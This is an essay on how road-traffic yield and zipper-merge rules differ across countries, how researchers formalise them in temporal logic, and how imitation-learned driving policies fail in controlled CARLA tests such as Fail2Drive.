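The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that underlies many national codes, defines giving way in its first article. In the text on Overheid.nl (2016), the Dutch government's legal portal, a driver who must give way may not continue a manoeuvre that "might compel the drivers of other vehicles" to change direction or speed "abruptly". The word "abruptly" allows a driver to make others slow down a little, but the definition sets no limit in metres per second squared. Because of "might", a driver can fail to yield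 even if nobody had to brake. "Compel" means that the manoeuvre must be the cause of the other driver's reaction. If a car on a roundabout brakes just after another has pulled out, its driver may be reacting to the entering car or to a pedestrian at the next exit, and only a reaction to the entering car counts.

Germany's road traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), uses a different threshold. Under §8(2), drivers who must yield may proceed only if they can see that they will neither endanger nor substantially hinder ("wesentlich behindert") the driver with priority. They must also show in good time that they will wait, above all by approaching at moderate speed. A driver who speeds up to the line and stops just short of it breaks this second requirement, even though they hinder nobody.

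Other countries have stricter rules. Dutch regulations define giving priority as letting the other drivers continue unhindered. Rule 133 of Britain's Highway Code lets drivers change lanes only if they will not "force another road user to change course or speed", with no exception for gentle braking. If a car pulls into a roundabout and the driver behind it lifts a foot off the accelerator, the entering driver has failed to yield under a literal reading of the Dutch definition, but probably not under the Convention's.

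### Roundabouts and narrowing lanes in different countries

In much of continental Europe, the driver on the right goes first unless signs or markings change this. The Connexion's *France's priorité à droite rule* traces the rule's spread to a 1926 international convention. Traffic on continental roundabouts circulates anticlockwise, so an entering car is to the right of the cars already on the roundabout. Without signs, the entering car therefore has priority.

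At most modern roundabouts, signs reverse this default. Cars circulating on a signed roundabout (*carrefour à sens giratoire*) have priority over every joining road, however important that road is, according to a ministry's answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. An old-style *rond-point* keeps the default. The most famous is the Place de l'Étoile around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, where entering cars still go first, according to The Connexion's *Why are French roundabouts so confusing?* The road-safety association Prévention Routière's *Memento Giratoire 2017* (2016) also uses Paris as its example of the older rule.

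Germany has both arrangements too. Circulating cars have priority only if the roundabout sign stands below a yield sign at the entry. Otherwise, the car from the right goes first. In Switzerland, the ordinance reproduced in FVS's *Circuler dans giratoires* requires entering drivers to slow down and yield to vehicles from the left. Britain's rule 185, in *Using the road 159 to 203*, gives priority to traffic from the right. Because British traffic circulates clockwise, this gives priority to cars already on the roundabout, whereas at the Étoile, where traffic circulates counterclockwise, priority from the right favours cars entering it. A language model trained on both rules would get one of them backwards if it did not connect them with the direction of traffic.

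In California, a driver at a yield sign, such as those at roundabout entries, must wait for vehicles already in the intersection and for those close enough to be an "immediate hazard". The rule does not mention left or right, and the driver must again judge what distance is close enough.

The rules for merging where a lane ends vary even more. German law requires zipper merging. Under §7(4), drivers in the continuing lane must let cars from the ending lane join immediately before the narrowing, with cars from the two lanes alternating. Belgium has required the same since 2014 and Switzerland since 2021. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) notes that the Vienna Convention has no such rule. Britain's rule 134 only recommends merging in turn, and only at very low speed, for instance on the approach to roadworks, and advises against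 it at high speed.

California's vehicle code has no zipper rule. Drivers may leave their lane only when they can do so with reasonable safety, so the burden falls on the driver whose lane ends. Minnesota's transport department, by contrast, promotes zipper merging in public campaigns. In Australia, the duty to yield depends on lane markings. Queensland Government guidance requires a driver whose marked lane ends to give way to traffic in the next lane. Where there are no lane markings, the driver who is behind gives way to the one who is ahead.

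### Three cars, three countries

Suppose car A is in the outer lane of a two-lane roundabout, and this lane is about to end. Car B is beside it in the inner lane, which continues. Car C waits to enter at the next arm, just after the narrowing.

In Germany, with both signs at the entry, C must yield to A and B. B must let A in if the last car through came from B's lane, and B goes next if it came from A's. If no car is ahead of them, the wording of §7(4) puts A after B, since each car from the ending lane joins after one from the continuing lane. C cannot claim a turn in the zipper merge. *RS OGH 1979/5/8 2Ob66/79* (1979), a headnote from Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, holds that the German zipper rule does not apply to situations governed by priority.

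B's duty does not give A a right to push in. A may change lanes only if doing so endangers nobody, and Esterle and colleagues cite a Düsseldorf ruling that a driver may not force a zipper merge if the other driver refuses. After a collision, courts often split the blame. The duties change if the road narrows from both sides, which has its own sign in Germany. The country's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in *Haftungsverteilung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2022) that neither lane then has regular priority and that the drivers must show mutual consideration.

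In Britain, C again waits. A should not make B change speed or course, but in a crawling queue the Highway Code recommends that the two take turns. At 30 mph, A should look for a gap or slow down. The Code's recommendations carry less legal weight than its "MUST" rules, which restate statutes.

At a signed roundabout in France, C waits and A must yield to B. A ministry stated in a written answer to the deputy Yann Galut that drivers must signal every lane change inside a roundabout and follow the priority rules when making it. At an old-style *rond-point*, A and B must both let C in. The Étoile itself has no marked lanes, so A and B would also have to settle between themselves where the lanes are.

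| Place and conditions | Between C and the circulating cars | Between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, yield and roundabout signs | C yields | They take turns, and B must let A in on A's turn |
| Germany, no signs | A and B yield to C | The same |
| Britain, crawling queue | C yields | The Highway Code advises taking turns |
| Britain, flowing traffic | C yields | A waits for a gap |
| France, signed roundabout | C yields | A yields to B |
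| France, old-style *rond-point* | A and B yield to C | A yields to B, if there are marked lanes |

A photograph of the three cars would look nearly the same in every row. The rows differ in the country, the signs at the entries, the speed, and which car went through most recently. B passed its entry sign several seconds earlier, so the sign is missing from the input of a policy that uses only the present moment. In behaviour cloning, the same situation *s* therefore occurs in the training data with several different actions *a*, all correct, unless *s* also includes a map or a memory of signs and recent traffic. More recordings do not resolve this ambiguity if the inputs leave out the information that distinguishes the cases.

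### Translating a yield rule into logic

One alternative to learning the rule is to write it so that a computer can check it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The operator □ means "always", and *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, discuss an LTL version of Britain's rule 172, on junctions with a give-way sign or broken white lines. Slightly simplified, it is

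□[ enters(car, junction) ∧ (brokenLine ∨ giveWaySign) → giveWay(car, mainRoad) ].

This formula tells a computer when the duty applies, but not what fulfils it, because "giveWay" is an undefined symbol. Metric temporal logic can fill in more, since it attaches durations to the operators. According to Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of such methods, researchers have used it for right-of-way rules at German urban intersections. For car C, a translation that follows the Convention's definition might be

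□[ enters(C) → for every car X: ( onRing(X) ∧ approaching(X, C) → □₍₀,₅₎ ( braking(X) ≤ *b* ∧ swerve(X) ≤ *s* ) ) ].

In words, C may enter only if no car approaching on the roundabout will have to brake harder than *b* or swerve more than *s* during the next five seconds. Someone has to set *b*, *s* and the five-second window, and define "approaching".

A car could count as approaching if it would reach C's entry within, say, five seconds at its present speed. But it may leave by an earlier exit, and C cannot rely on its indicator, since under rule 170 of the Highway Code waiting drivers should not assume that a signalling car will turn. If "might compel" includes the chance that the car stays on the roundabout, C has to treat it as approaching until it turns off.

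The braking threshold makes an even larger difference. Suppose B circulates at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, and C needs four seconds to pull out and get clear. If B is 25 m away, it would arrive after three seconds, so to arrive after four it must brake at *a* = 2(*vt* − *D*)/*t*² = 2(33.3 − 25)/16, or about 1.0 m/s², which passengers barely notice. If B is only 15 m away, it must brake at about 2.3 m/s² and comes almost to a stop. With *b* = 3, C counts as having yielded in both cases. With *b* = 2 it yielded only in the first, and with *b* = 0.5 in neither. None of the statutes quoted above specifies a braking threshold.

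Signal temporal logic at least shows how close a case is to breaking a rule, because it assigns each rule a margin instead of a yes or no. Here the margin is *b* minus the actual braking, so with *b* = 2, the first case scores +1.0 and the second −0.3. Manas and colleagues consider this useful for vague legal terms such as a "sufficient" distance, although someone still has to set the threshold.

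The formula also doesn't account for why B brakes, so it counts C as failing to yield even if B brakes for a pedestrian. An engineer could replay the scene in simulation without C and check whether B still brakes, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are. B might also brake out of courtesy. Under §11(3) of the German code, drivers may rely on another driver's waiver of priority only if the two have reached an understanding. The formula therefore needs an exception for courtesy, and C needs to recognise a wave or a flash of the headlights.

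### Space, clocks and conflicting rules

LTL describes the order of events but cannot conveniently express where the cars are, so Schwammberger and Alves extend a spatial logic in which a formula divides the road ahead into intervals. The expression re(C) ⌢ free means that free road directly follows the stretch that car C occupies. A safe gap is a free interval inside the junction at least as long as size(C). They also distinguish the space a car occupies from the space it "claims", as a driver does by indicating. The model has no pavements along which pedestrians could approach, so it includes them only as fixed objects that are either present or absent.

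*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), by the same researchers, adds clocks. Its timed automaton for rule 170 starts in a state "away from the junction" and moves to "at the junction" once the car is closer than a distance *d*. If no collision threatens and no pedestrian is ahead, it spends between *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds checking for a safe gap. If there is one, the car enters. Otherwise the automaton returns to the previous state and checks again, as many times as necessary. The paper leaves the values of *d*, *t*₁, *t*₂ and size(C) for later, since the safe gap depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

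*Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) also describes the roads in logic. It represents a roundabout as a ring of segments with alternating entrances and exits. It formalises the priority rules for junctions where every arm has a stop sign. If two cars have waited equally long, the one on the left stays at its entrance until the one on the right is in the junction. In practice, two measured waiting times are almost never exactly equal, so a programmer would need to add a tolerance, another number that the traffic rule does not supply.

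Rules can also contradict each other, as Esterle and colleagues found in the German code. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but the zipper rule obliges drivers to let others in where a lane ends, and the code does not make the zipper rule an exception. "Rulebooks" ranks the rules so that a planner breaks the least important one when they conflict. For car A, avoiding a collision might rank above yielding to B, and yielding to B above keeping traffic moving. A would then stop at the end of its lane if B's lane were full. The ranking does not define how much braking by B counts as a failure to yield by A. Alves and Schwammberger doubt that one ranking can fit all situations.

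Henry Prakken's 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law, *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, discusses exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, and the common sense that drivers need to apply the rules. A more expressive notation does not remove these problems, because they concern the content of the law more than the choice of logic. Existing formalisations are also incomplete. Schwammberger and Alves formalised three of the Highway Code's 14 junction rules, and Esterle and colleagues left right of way for future work. A developer who wants to replace learned yielding with written rules does not yet have a complete set to use.

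### How recorded drivers scored against the zipper rule

Esterle and colleagues did translate the zipper merge completely. Call the car directly ahead of B car J. With the letters used above, their formula is

□[ left(B, A) ∧ ¬ahead(B, A) ∧ near(B, A) ∧ laneEnds(A) ∧ directlyAhead(J, B) ∧ ¬merged(B) ∧ ( (directlyAhead(J, B) ∨ merged(J)) U merged(B) ) → □( merged(B) ∧ merged(J) → ¬directlyAhead(J, B) ) ].

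The first half describes a situation in which B is to the left of A and not in front of it, the two are close together, A's lane is ending, and B is following J towards the narrowing. The second half states the duty. Once J and B have both passed the merging point, J must no longer be directly ahead of B, because A should be between them.

Even this careful version differs from the statute. It covers only lanes that end on the right, and it does not record which lane J came from. If J had just moved over early from A's lane, it would be B's turn, but the formula would still require B to let a second car in. The formula also counts a breach against B when A hesitates and drops back of its own accord.

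Esterle and colleagues ran the formula on recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset, which contains dense merging scenes from several countries. A monitor flagged each vehicle that broke a rule. About 1% of the vehicles at a German merge broke the zipper rule, compared with just over 2% on a Chinese motorway. Cars within 5 m counted as "near". A lane counted as ending when 55 m remained in Germany and 20 m in China, because the German lane begins to narrow much earlier.

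These figures suggest that a policy could learn zipper merging from recordings, at least at such sites, but they probably overstate how often drivers comply. The percentages include vehicles that never had to let anyone in. The researchers also refined their definitions using the same kind of data, on the reasonable assumption that a rule nearly everyone breaks is probably a faulty translation, which brings the formal rule closer to what drivers do. In addition, the Chinese figure measures conduct against a rule derived from German law.

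The same drivers were much worse at keeping a safe distance. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time and Chinese drivers about 4%. An earlier analysis by other researchers found far fewer violations because its safe distance did not include a reaction time, whereas Esterle and colleagues allowed one second. A policy that copied the German drivers perfectly would therefore almost always merge in turn, but it would also follow too closely as often as they do.

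### The gaps people take

In practice, C needs a long enough gap in the circulating traffic. Traffic engineers call the shortest gap a driver would accept the critical gap. They cannot observe it directly, but if a driver refuses a gap of 3.8 seconds and takes the next one, of 6.1 seconds, the critical gap lies somewhere between. They estimate the average from many such pairs. In a 2007 report, Lee Rodegerdts and colleagues estimated it at about 5 seconds for single-lane roundabouts in the United States, with site averages from 4.2 to 5.9 seconds. German capacity calculations commonly use about 4.1 seconds. A policy trained on cautious American entries might therefore annoy drivers behind it in Germany without breaking any rule.

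Peng and colleagues examined what drivers base this choice on, using their own recordings and two public datasets to cover roundabouts of several sizes and shapes. The distance to the approaching car, measured along the curve of the roundabout, separated accepted from refused gaps best, and the time gap did equally well. But at an intersection in Wyoming where drivers turned left across oncoming traffic, distance alone predicted 89.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 83.3% for time. Peng and colleagues suspect that people can judge the speed of a car that crosses their field of view, as on a roundabout, but not of one coming straight at them.

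At the same intersection, drivers who crept forward accepted shorter gaps than those who had stopped, while snow and time spent waiting made no noticeable difference. The Wyoming result comes from a single site, and only from daylight recordings because the software could not locate vehicles accurately at night. Still, it shows that recordings contain regularities that are not in any statute and that a policy trained to imitate drivers could learn.

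Drivers also take turns when no law requires it. In a 2005 study of congested motorway merges in North America, Michael Cassidy and Soyoung Ahn found that cars from the two approaches entered in a nearly constant ratio at each site, but the ratio differed between sites. So even a stable custom may not be "one from each lane". Field trials at roadworks mostly measured traffic flow. In the 1990s, University of Nebraska researchers observed about three-quarters fewer forced merges where signs in Pennsylvania told drivers to use both lanes to the end and take turns. A later trial in Virginia found no statistically significant increase in the number of cars getting through. The trials suggest that signs can change how people merge, but do not show how often an individual driver refuses to let another in.

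### The planner that never finds a gap

A car that needs much longer gaps than people do may hardly ever move. Suppose 900 cars an hour (*q* = 0.25 per second) pass C's entry at random times. The share of gaps longer than *g* seconds is then e^(−*qg*), and the average wait for the first such gap is (e^(*qg*) − *qg* − 1)/*q*.

| Shortest gap the car accepts | Share of gaps that are long enough | Average wait |
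|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 29% | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 8% | 35 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 2% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 0.7% | 9.5 minutes |

Real traffic arrives in bunches, so the exact waits would differ, but they would still rise steeply. A planner can end up requiring such long gaps through small, reasonable steps. If it guards against a circulating car accelerating at 2 m/s², it must allow for that car travelling an extra 16 m over four seconds, a distance that takes about two seconds to cover at 30 km/h. Over six seconds the extra distance is 36 m, which takes more than four seconds at the same speed. This turns a five-second gap into a nine-second one, and allowing for sensor errors lengthens it further.

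Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), which studied robots that move through crowds and predict each person's path separately. As the crowd gets denser, the predicted positions cover all the space ahead, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops. Even with exact predictions of how each person would walk if left alone, a robot could find no way through a dense crowd, because the openings that people use appear only when someone makes room. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the robot's and the people's movements jointly, so that the plan includes other people stepping aside. In later trials in a university cafeteria, with 488 runs, a planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one.

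Pedestrians can stop or sidestep more easily than cars, so these numbers do not carry over to roads, but the logic applies closely to car A. In a full lane, cars follow each other about two seconds apart, and a five-second gap may never open by itself. A gets in because B sees it coming and slows down. A planner that treats B's speed as fixed will wait at the end of the lane until the queue clears, while one that assumes B will slow down will sometimes be wrong. German law requires B to make room, but A still has to check that B is doing so.

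Driverless cars on public roads have shown milder versions of this fault. Peng and colleagues report many complaints from Phoenix and San Francisco that the cars took too long to turn left across traffic. Some started into a safe gap and then braked hard. Recordings of human driving are a natural way to correct this, since they contain thousands of examples of one driver edging forward and another making room. This evidence favours learning, including learning from recordings alone, over a planner with fixed safety margins. It does not show that the gaps people accept are right for a car that may see better and react faster.

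### Custom, law and a modest checker

Peng and colleagues propose to make an automated car's decisions statistically indistinguishable from those of local drivers. This is sensible for gap acceptance, because the law specifies no minimum gap and a car that drives like those around it is easier to predict. It is less sensible for following distance, where a policy trained on the German recordings would learn to tailgate. The training data records only what people did, so an imitating policy cannot distinguish customs that settle what the law leaves open from habits that break the law. Recordings also go out of date when the law changes. Drivers in Swiss footage from 2020 had no duty to merge in turn, so a policy trained on that footage would not learn the duty that took effect in January 2021.

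A reward for yielding in simulated practice also needs values for *b* and for "approaching". A team at the University of Tartu that trains policies by self-play says it has no general test of whether a car yielded. Pretraining on text supplies the wording of the rules, including exceptions that recordings rarely show, but that wording contains the imprecise terms "abruptly" and "substantially".

Developers may not need a full formalisation, though. A program that catches only clear violations is much easier to write. It could count an entry as a failure to yield if a circulating car had to brake at more than 4 m/s², accept it if no car had to brake at more than 0.5 m/s², and pass everything in between to a person. Such a program can remove the worst examples from recordings before training, penalise the worst behaviour in simulation, and count failures in tests. Bozga and Sifakis show that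 no algorithm can decide for every set of rules in their logic whether any traffic scene could satisfy them all, but that checking one recorded scene against a given rule only requires going through the cars and road segments in it.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) presents a system for Britain's junction rules that divides the work in a similar way. Monitors watch simulated cars and log possible violations, and validators then decide whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception. This makes the vague terms less of an obstacle, because the monitor does not have to settle them on the spot. The paper demonstrates the system only in a small simulation with three roads and two junctions, and assumes that the sensors are always right. On a real road, the monitor would also have to estimate from camera images how hard another car is braking.

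A car that never enters the roundabout never fails to yield, so training a policy only against a checker for such failures would push it towards freezing at the entry. But §3(2) of the German traffic code also forbids driving so slowly without good reason that it impedes traffic, and §1(2) forbids hindering others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Neither paragraph gives a time limit for waiting, but engineers can use recordings to judge whether a car waits too long, by counting the gaps it refuses that nearly all local drivers would have taken.

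## Controlled tests of policies trained by imitation

A policy can wait at every roundabout entry where the recorded driver waited without having learned to yield. It may wait because the car ahead waited, or because its own speed is already low. Such shortcuts often can't be detected from recordings, so researchers test for them experimentally. They build two scenes with the same road and other traffic that differ in one respect, then let the policy drive through both, several times if the outcome is partly random. If the policy handles one scene and fails in the other, the change caused the failure.

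Controlled tests of policies trained by imitation nearly always take place in a simulator, because researchers can't repeat a real drive with one car removed and everything else unchanged. In many of these tests, the policy learned from a rule-based program that drives well in the simulator, rather than from people. Those tests therefore evaluate imitation learning as a method more directly than they evaluate what a policy can learn from recordings of human driving.

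### Right action, wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn from the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recordings closely, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well. The network with the visible light has learned to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only once the brake is pressed, that network has no cue to start braking.

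Validation on held-out recordings does not reveal this error, because the light and the brake go together in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the policy chooses the actions. Training fits p(*A* | *X*), the probability of action *A* when *X* is observed, but a robust policy needs p(*A* | do(*X*)), the probability that the driver would take action *A* if someone set *X* by hand. For example, the driver would not brake because a mechanic had switched the light on.

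De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out examples but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received its own past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one without them, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

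Their remedy is a network that can run on any subset of its inputs. With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* subsets, and the right one must contain the true causes of the driver's actions. To find it, they either let the network act using different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask an expert about situations in which different subsets lead to different actions. Both methods need more than the original recordings, because in general passive observation alone is not enough to determine which of two correlated things is the cause.

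Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the fault in a policy they tested in CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns. The policy tended to stop too often and had trouble starting again. This happens because a stopped car in the training data almost always stays stopped from one moment to the next. For example, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, supplies about 300 examples with a speed of zero, and staying put is correct in all but the last. A policy that stays stopped whenever its speed is zero is therefore right in more than 99% of these examples without using the light.

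Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They reduced it by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, which encourages the network to use visual cues. They also found that more demonstrations could make driving in unfamiliar surroundings worse, because the extra hours mostly repeated a few common behaviours. A later remedy, in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), still left some cars stuck at traffic lights. The movement of other vehicles could get a stuck car going again, which helps in a queue, but the car still needs to respond to the light itself. At a roundabout entry, a policy with this fault would look like the over-cautious planner that never finds a gap, but changing its safety margins would not fix it.

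The problem persists in end-to-end planners newer than the small networks of 2019. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues described these planners as driving "by inertia" instead of by sight. To measure this, they falsified the speed reading and left the camera images unchanged. A planner called VAD completed 16.9% of a set of short CARLA routes without a failure when the reading was correct, 13.2% when it showed half the true speed, and 3.5% when it showed zero.

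Tang and colleagues' own design computes one plan from the scene without the speed reading and another mainly from the car's motion, then merges the two. When the speed reading was set to zero, its success rate fell from 19.2% to 5.8%. That is a relative drop of 70%, compared with 80% for VAD, so the design only partly fixes the problem. The test also somewhat overstates the problem, because a planner needs the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds, and even a planner with no shortcuts would do worse with a false reading.

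### A planner with perfect sight

Leaving the car's current speed out of the input also has a drawback. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, omitted it because early versions of their planner drove worse with it. The finished network seemed to infer the car's speed from the speed limit instead. When the researchers raised the limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as it would for a faster car.

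PlanT 2.0 makes such tests easy because its input is a list of nearby objects and their true positions, supplied by the simulator, rather than images. A researcher can move a traffic cone in the list and see how the plan changes. The network learned from about 500,000 moments of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state.

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a warning sign with cones behind it blocks the car's lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the whole site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the network still planned to swerve. When they left the sign in the car's path but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight on. The network had learned to react to cones, largely regardless of where the obstacle was.

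The policy learned another shortcut from its teacher, PDM-Lite, which pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. In the demonstrations, a car that has begun to turn out therefore always has a clear road. The researchers took four scenes with oncoming traffic and rotated the car by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. Recordings of careful drivers could teach a similar shortcut at a roundabout. A car whose nose is past the yield line has nearly always found a gap, so its position predicts acceleration about as well as the gap does. A policy that relied on position would not stop for a circulating car that appeared late.

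The way CARLA times its scenarios caused a third kind of error. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The network learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and brake before anything moved. But CARLA times the parked car's departure by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays the departure. The policy's car then got close to the parked car before it had pulled out, which never happened in training. When the parked car was less than six metres away, the network planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

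Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of these faults to the training data, because the scenarios were too uniform and the teacher always drove in the same way. Nearly 40% of the data came from Town 13, the simulated town that also contains the official validation routes. When the researchers replaced this data with repeated data from other towns, the driving score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, compared with 61.6 for PDM-Lite. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the network lost familiarity with the town as well as variety in its training data.

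### One hundred pairs of routes

Most of the edits to PlanT 2.0's input tested a plan for a single moment. In April 2026 the same team published *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a closed-loop test with 100 pairs of routes in Town 13. The routes average 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario or ordinary driving. The other has the same location and traffic but one change, drawn from 17 new classes of scenario. For example, an animal may cross instead of a pedestrian, or the car ahead may brake hard without brake lights.

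The researchers tested seven learned systems, with three runs each, and an extended version of PDM-Lite. None of the learned systems had trained on the new scenarios, though the rules allow pretraining on other images and text. The success rate is the share of routes that a system completes without a failure.

| System | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
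|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion (with a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo (with a language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
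| Extended PDM-Lite (rule-based) | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average relative drop in success for the learned systems was 22.8%. Their average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The changes also erased most of the differences between the best four systems, which ranged from 71% to 85% on familiar routes but only from 55% to 61% on the changed ones. Much of the progress on standard CARLA routes therefore did not carry over.

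Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the changes into four categories and compared the best four systems on a score that combines success with a penalty-weighted measure of progress. The score fell by only about 4% on average in the robustness category, where the change should make no difference, such as a construction site beside the road. It fell by 7.2% where the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, and by 33.6% where it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. The largest drop, 53.6%, came where the car had to do something it had rarely or never seen in training, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

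The systems coped fairly well when only the appearance of things had changed and a known response was still right. Three of the four stopped as reliably as before at stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers. Two of them recognised deer and zebras, which have long legs, more often than pigs and crocodiles. But every system had a combined score below 23 out of 100 when there were unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, such as objects that CARLA does not normally place on roads. TransFuser++ sometimes drove into obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data.

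The blocked roads produced some of the worst failures. Trucks, vans or hay bales closed every lane, and the car only had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell the most of the four policies, by 69.5%. TransFuser++'s score fell the least, by 26.7%, but in one scene it detected the vehicle in its path and still planned to continue at full speed.

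In a more extreme version, a wall blocked the road. In most cases, it was printed with a full-size photograph of a road. All four systems fell from a combined score of nearly 100 to zero. SimLingo continued along the road in the picture and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although its lidar measures distance and the photograph was flat.

Poor perception explains part of this, especially for the camera systems, but not all of it. PlanT 2.0 was given the position of every truck and hay bale. It had the highest success rate of the learned systems on familiar routes, but also the largest relative drop on changed ones. It lacked the general rule that a car should stop if something solid blocks the road ahead. Its training never required that rule, because every obstacle in the training data left a way past.

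A smaller result concerns right of way. In one standard scenario, an emergency vehicle crosses a junction although the policy's car has the right of way. When the researchers replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles cross when another car has the right of way. A human driver with the right of way also expects others to wait, but brakes when it becomes clear that one of them won't.

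The rule-based program's 95.3% does not support the conclusion that written rules generalise better than learned policies. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program, PDM-Lite, to handle these very scenarios so they could check that the routes could be driven. Its programmers therefore knew the scenarios in advance, while the benchmark's rules kept them out of the learned systems' training. A fair comparison would use a rule-based planner whose programmers had never seen the 17 classes.

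The numbers for individual scenarios are also rough, since most classes contain only five pairs of routes.

### From a simulated town to a real fleet

CARLA has few kinds of objects, and its standard scenarios place them in much the same way every time. Real recordings are far more varied. They show roadworks on either side of the road, with cones, barrels, fences or just a parked digger. A policy that swerved whenever it saw cones would often be wrong on such data, and training would correct it. The 22.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how well a system trained on data from a real fleet would do in a changed scene.

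The mechanism carries over to real driving. If a cue and the true reason coincide in every example, imitation does not favour the true reason, and a good score on familiar routes does not show which of the two the network has learned. In ordinary traffic, a large fleet records cases that separate most such pairs. It records far fewer for events it has met only a handful of times, or for a custom that holds at one junction, so the CARLA experiments matter most for these rare cases. For example, a network that has seen three fully blocked roads, all closed by fallen trees, is in much the same position as PlanT 2.0 before the hay bales.

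Unlike PDM-Lite, human drivers pull out at different distances, change their minds, and sometimes brake halfway through a manoeuvre, so a policy trained on recordings of them should learn fewer shortcuts like the one based on the car's rotation.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. That seems right for a method that learns in CARLA. But a system that learned from real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look unlike anything it has seen, so "necessary" is too strong for such a system.

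### Learning from its own mistakes

The gap can change even without training on the new scenarios. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (August 2026) trained SimLingo further with a form of DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the policy's own driving. The policy drove CARLA's public training routes, and an expert program took over when the policy broke a rule, collided, got stuck or came close to an unavoidable crash. The researchers mixed about 51,000 moments from these drives with the original data to form the new training set.

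The researchers had first simulated where the plans of the usual expert, PDM-Lite, would lead. About 30% of the plans it suggested in the two seconds before a collision would still have ended in one. PDM-Lite follows a fixed path and mainly brakes, which is sometimes not enough. The new expert also tries to steer around the danger. It takes over near the last moment at which it can still find a way to avoid the collision. It bases its plans only on vehicles that SimLingo's front camera can see, because SimLingo could not reproduce reactions to vehicles it cannot see.

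This restriction makes the expert drive worse, but policies apparently learn more from it. On a standard set of CARLA routes, the new expert succeeded 82% of the time and PDM-Lite 92%. The policy that learned from the new expert reached 73.5%, compared with 66.7% for one corrected by PDM-Lite. The two training procedures also differed in when the expert took over, so the choice of expert may not account for the whole difference.

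Success rose from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive's changed routes and stayed at about 80% on the familiar ones. The gain was largest for unfamiliar behaviour, where the combined score doubled from 31 to 62. The policy now succeeded on four of the five fully blocked roads, although its training routes contained no such scene. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned more generally to slow down when something blocks the way. The policy succeeded in only one of five attempts on the routes with a wall.

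In scenes where the change should make no difference, the combined score fell from 87 to 81, probably because the more cautious policy hesitated near harmless roadworks and ran out of time. On the standard routes, success at merging rose from 54% to 67%, but success at giving way fell from 53% to 50%. One likely reason for the weak result at giving way is that SimLingo has no rear camera, so it cannot see an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

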